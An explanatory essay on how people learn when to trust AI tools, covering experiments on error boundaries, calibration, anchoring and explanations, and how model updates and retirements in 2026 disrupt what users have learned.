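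A tool that gives 20 right answers in a row could still have an error rate of nearly 14% by the usual statistical standard, because a tool that is wrong 14% of the time would get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time. Lowering the highest plausible error rate to 1% would take about 300 right answers in a row.

These figures are reliable only if the trials are independent and resemble the user's later questions. Twenty good summaries of short emails are little evidence of how well the tool will summarise a contract.

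Users can also ask the same question twice. If each run independently has an 80% chance of being right, exactly one of the two will be right 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. But a tool can be right 80% of the time in other ways, and the table compares three tools with that accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

| How the tool goes wrong | Two runs differ in correctness | Majority of three runs is right |
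|---|---|---|
| Every question has an 80% chance on every run | 32% | 90% |
| Half the questions always come out right, and the rest come out right 60% of the time | 24% | 82% |
| Four questions in five always come out right, and the fifth always wrong | 0% | 80% |

So two runs of a tool that is right 80% of the time will disagree on at most 32% of questions on average. When two answers to a yes-or-no question disagree, one must be wrong, and the user knows to check. When they agree, the user learns a lot if he has the first tool and nothing if he has the third, and he usually doesn't know which kind he has.

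### Learning Marvin's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Workers recruited online decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept the advice or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects directly and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

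With these payments, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, since 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. The following examples of 100 objects use the real payments but invented error patterns.

| Marvin's mistakes | What the worker does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 small circles | Accepts everything | Nothing |
| All 20 small circles | Computes the small circles and accepts the rest | $3.20 |
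| 15 objects with nothing in common | Accepts everything | $1.00 |

A worker can therefore earn more with a less accurate Marvin if its mistakes follow a pattern he can learn.

Workers in the experiment learned with practice. One played with a Marvin that was wrong about small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After she learned to distrust the blue ones, she slipped up again on a red one. She apparently realised only then that colour made no difference, and she made far fewer mistakes after about the 45th object. Her early rule was too narrow, while other people make theirs too broad and distrust every small object.

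Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the system's mistakes than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to rule out.

The researchers then made the pattern less reliable. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and always right about the others, and workers still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%, with little sign of learning.

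The payments may partly explain that last result. If Marvin is right 85% of the time about the other objects, accepting its advice earns an average of one cent per object, compared with four when it is always right. Even a worker who understood the pattern perfectly therefore had little to gain from using it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each version to remove people who were not trying, which probably removed some honest workers who had failed to learn. The average person may find even the simple patterns harder than the results suggest.

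Marvin's workers learned the correct answer after every decision, and each object had only a few features. A chatbot question has no fixed list of features, so a user who suspects that the chatbot is bad at "history" may never consider that it is bad at questions that contain a false assumption.

Few researchers have followed up on the comparison between orderly and disorderly mistakes. In July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* still reported little earlier research on how different error patterns affect people who work with AI.

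### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using standard test questions covering 79 subjects and types of puzzle.

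For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, did not change how well they expected the system to do at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and asked about those more often. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, the best program could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a program that used only whether the earlier answer was right. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways, which a designer could try to predict.

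Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The program predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, a right answer to a simple question about colour is unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the model can do difficult chemistry, but a wrong one might. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a mistake is more informative than a success if people expect the model to get easy questions right.

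Generalising like this can cause more trouble with a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees that the first model is limited and uses it only for arithmetic, but she concludes that the second can do any mathematics and uses it for everything. If she asks the second model 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 out of 300 right, while the first gets all 100 of its arithmetic questions right. Whether she is better off with the second model depends on how much the 100 wrong answers harm her.

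The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score weighs a wrong answer that the user trusted against a right answer that the user could have had. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, using the model makes sense only when its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). Marvin's payments correspond to α = 4, which gives a threshold of 80%, and a 99% threshold corresponds to α = 99. The table gives three models' scores at different thresholds. A higher score means the model's successes and failures fit people's expectations better.

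| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (its largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models when mistakes matter little and worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models.

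The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. People would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and the figures for GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only about a percentage point. The researchers estimated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap this small could be chance, although the score also falls steadily as size increases across the three versions of Llama-2. The expectations come from the trained program, not from people who had used these models.

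The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, because it is divided by that number. A model that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong could score lower than one that gets 60 wrong, despite misleading its user far less often. Participants also based each revised estimate on a single earlier answer. All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they learned more about language models.

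Rare errors may pose a bigger problem for users of current models. If a tool gets 1 in 100 answers wrong, a user has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 uses, and so learns little about when it is likely to be wrong. The same is true of drivers whose cruise control rarely fails.

### Estimating accuracy, and first impressions

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his group, examines how well people judge individual answers from a language model. Participants read each answer with its explanation and rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% confident in ten answers and six are right, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Averaging these gaps across all levels of confidence gives the expected calibration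 error.

People's error in judging how likely answers were to be right was much larger than that of confidence figures taken from the models themselves. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' usual explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the confidence figures show that the models held useful information about which answers were doubtful.

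Users' first impressions of a system can lead them to misjudge it in lasting ways. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Mahsan Nourani and colleagues asked people to check whether cooks in videos had followed kitchen rules, with help from an AI that recognised some activities better than others. People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated its abilities.

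The group that made more errors understood the AI's overall abilities more accurately. Correctly estimating its average accuracy evidently didn't stop them from accepting particular wrong answers. If first impressions also anchor chatbot users, the one-third of new users who see five right answers in a row may be slow to notice later mistakes.

### What helps

Feedback helped Marvin's workers, who saw the result of every decision. Chatbot users often get no feedback, because they ask about things they don't know. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers and its user notices half of them. He will think it is right 90% of the time, and more practice will not correct his estimate. He can correct it by sometimes asking questions whose answers he knows, or by checking a random sample of answers instead of only those that look odd.

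Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people need to understand the subject, how the AI processes information, and where their own abilities and the AI's complement each other. They propose that people learn the last of these through feedback on performance. They also warn that a person's thinking may drift towards the AI's, which would leave fewer mistakes that only the person can catch. Their framework is a set of predictions for other researchers to test.

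Stated confidence could save users from learning the error boundary. If Marvin had displayed a reliable probability of being right for each object, workers could have accepted its advice whenever that probability was above 80%. In a further experiment, Steyvers's group changed the models' explanations to reflect their internal confidence, and people judged accuracy better. But longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people have trouble interpreting probabilities and even plain statements of a system's accuracy, so displaying a percentage may not be enough.

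Another approach is to tell people where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions, based on developers' testing, of how a system performs on particular kinds of case. In experiments with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, such descriptions could improve decisions by helping people spot the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it performed well. This method works only for failures developers have found and can describe in a sentence.

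Explanations of individual answers have helped less. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than either they or the AI did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, in the writing-assistant experiment, people who understood the system better did not catch more of its mistakes.

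An explanation may describe how a system reached its answer without giving any sign that the answer is wrong, and checking the explanation can take as long as doing the task. Incorrect explanations can also distort people's mental models, as they did in a 2024 study by Philipp Spitzer and colleagues that Holstein and Satzger cite. This fits the lesson of the starship control panel, that information helps when people can infer from it what to do.

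### When the system changes

An update can make a system more accurate but still leave its users worse off, as Bansal and colleagues showed in a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They call an update backward compatible if the new version is still right wherever the old one was, and measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that stay correct.

In the invented example, suppose the worker has learned to compute small circles, and an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

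| Marvin's mistakes in 100 objects | Correct cases that stay correct | Worker with the old belief earns | Worker who learns the new pattern earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 20 small circles | – | $3.20 | – |
| After a compatible update: 10 small blue circles | 100% | $3.20 | $3.60 |
| After an incompatible update: 10 large red squares | 88% | $1.20 | $3.60 |

After the incompatible update, the worker earns nearly two-thirds less until he learns where the new mistakes are. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers penalise new errors during training, even if this slightly reduces accuracy.

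Chatbot users face such changes every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, claiming that it could plan, use tools and check its own output with less supervision (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 2026). Within weeks the company changed the writing style of one version, GPT-5.5 Instant, but kept its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes the aim as more natural replies with fewer long bulleted lists. That description does not show whether the model's errors also changed.

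On 12 June, OpenAI removed the GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). A user could then return to a long chat whose earlier answers came from a different system. He might reasonably use those answers to predict how the next one would turn out, although some of what he had learned might no longer apply.

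GPT-5.5 was due to be retired next. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives the date as 14 October, less than six months after the model's release. The removal probably went ahead, because OpenAI later set 23 December as the date for removing the next model, GPT-5.6, and said that it would generally retire models two generations back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that announcement but does not confirm whether GPT-5.5 was removed on 14 October.

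Six months is too short to learn an error boundary by testing. A user who wanted to check 20 answers for each of ten kinds of task would need 200 checks. At one a day, the user would still have been testing GPT-5.5 when it was due to be withdrawn. Even if every answer were correct, the error rate for each kind of task could still be nearly 14%.

Some users objected to losing GPT-5.6. One called it the last great writing model, and another complained that GPT-6 summarised too much. They may be right that the new models do some things worse. They may also have spent months learning what to ask GPT-5.6 and how to ask it, and now have to start again. We can't tell from complaints on social media how far either explanation applies, or how many people were content with the change.

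Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface (API) have more control, because they can choose a specific model and test a replacement before switching. They kept access to GPT-5.5 after its planned removal from ChatGPT, and on 1 December it still had no shutdown date in the API, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down the older GPT-5 on 11 December, after which programs that request it get an error message instead of an answer from another model. The error is inconvenient, but it lets developers know that the system has changed.
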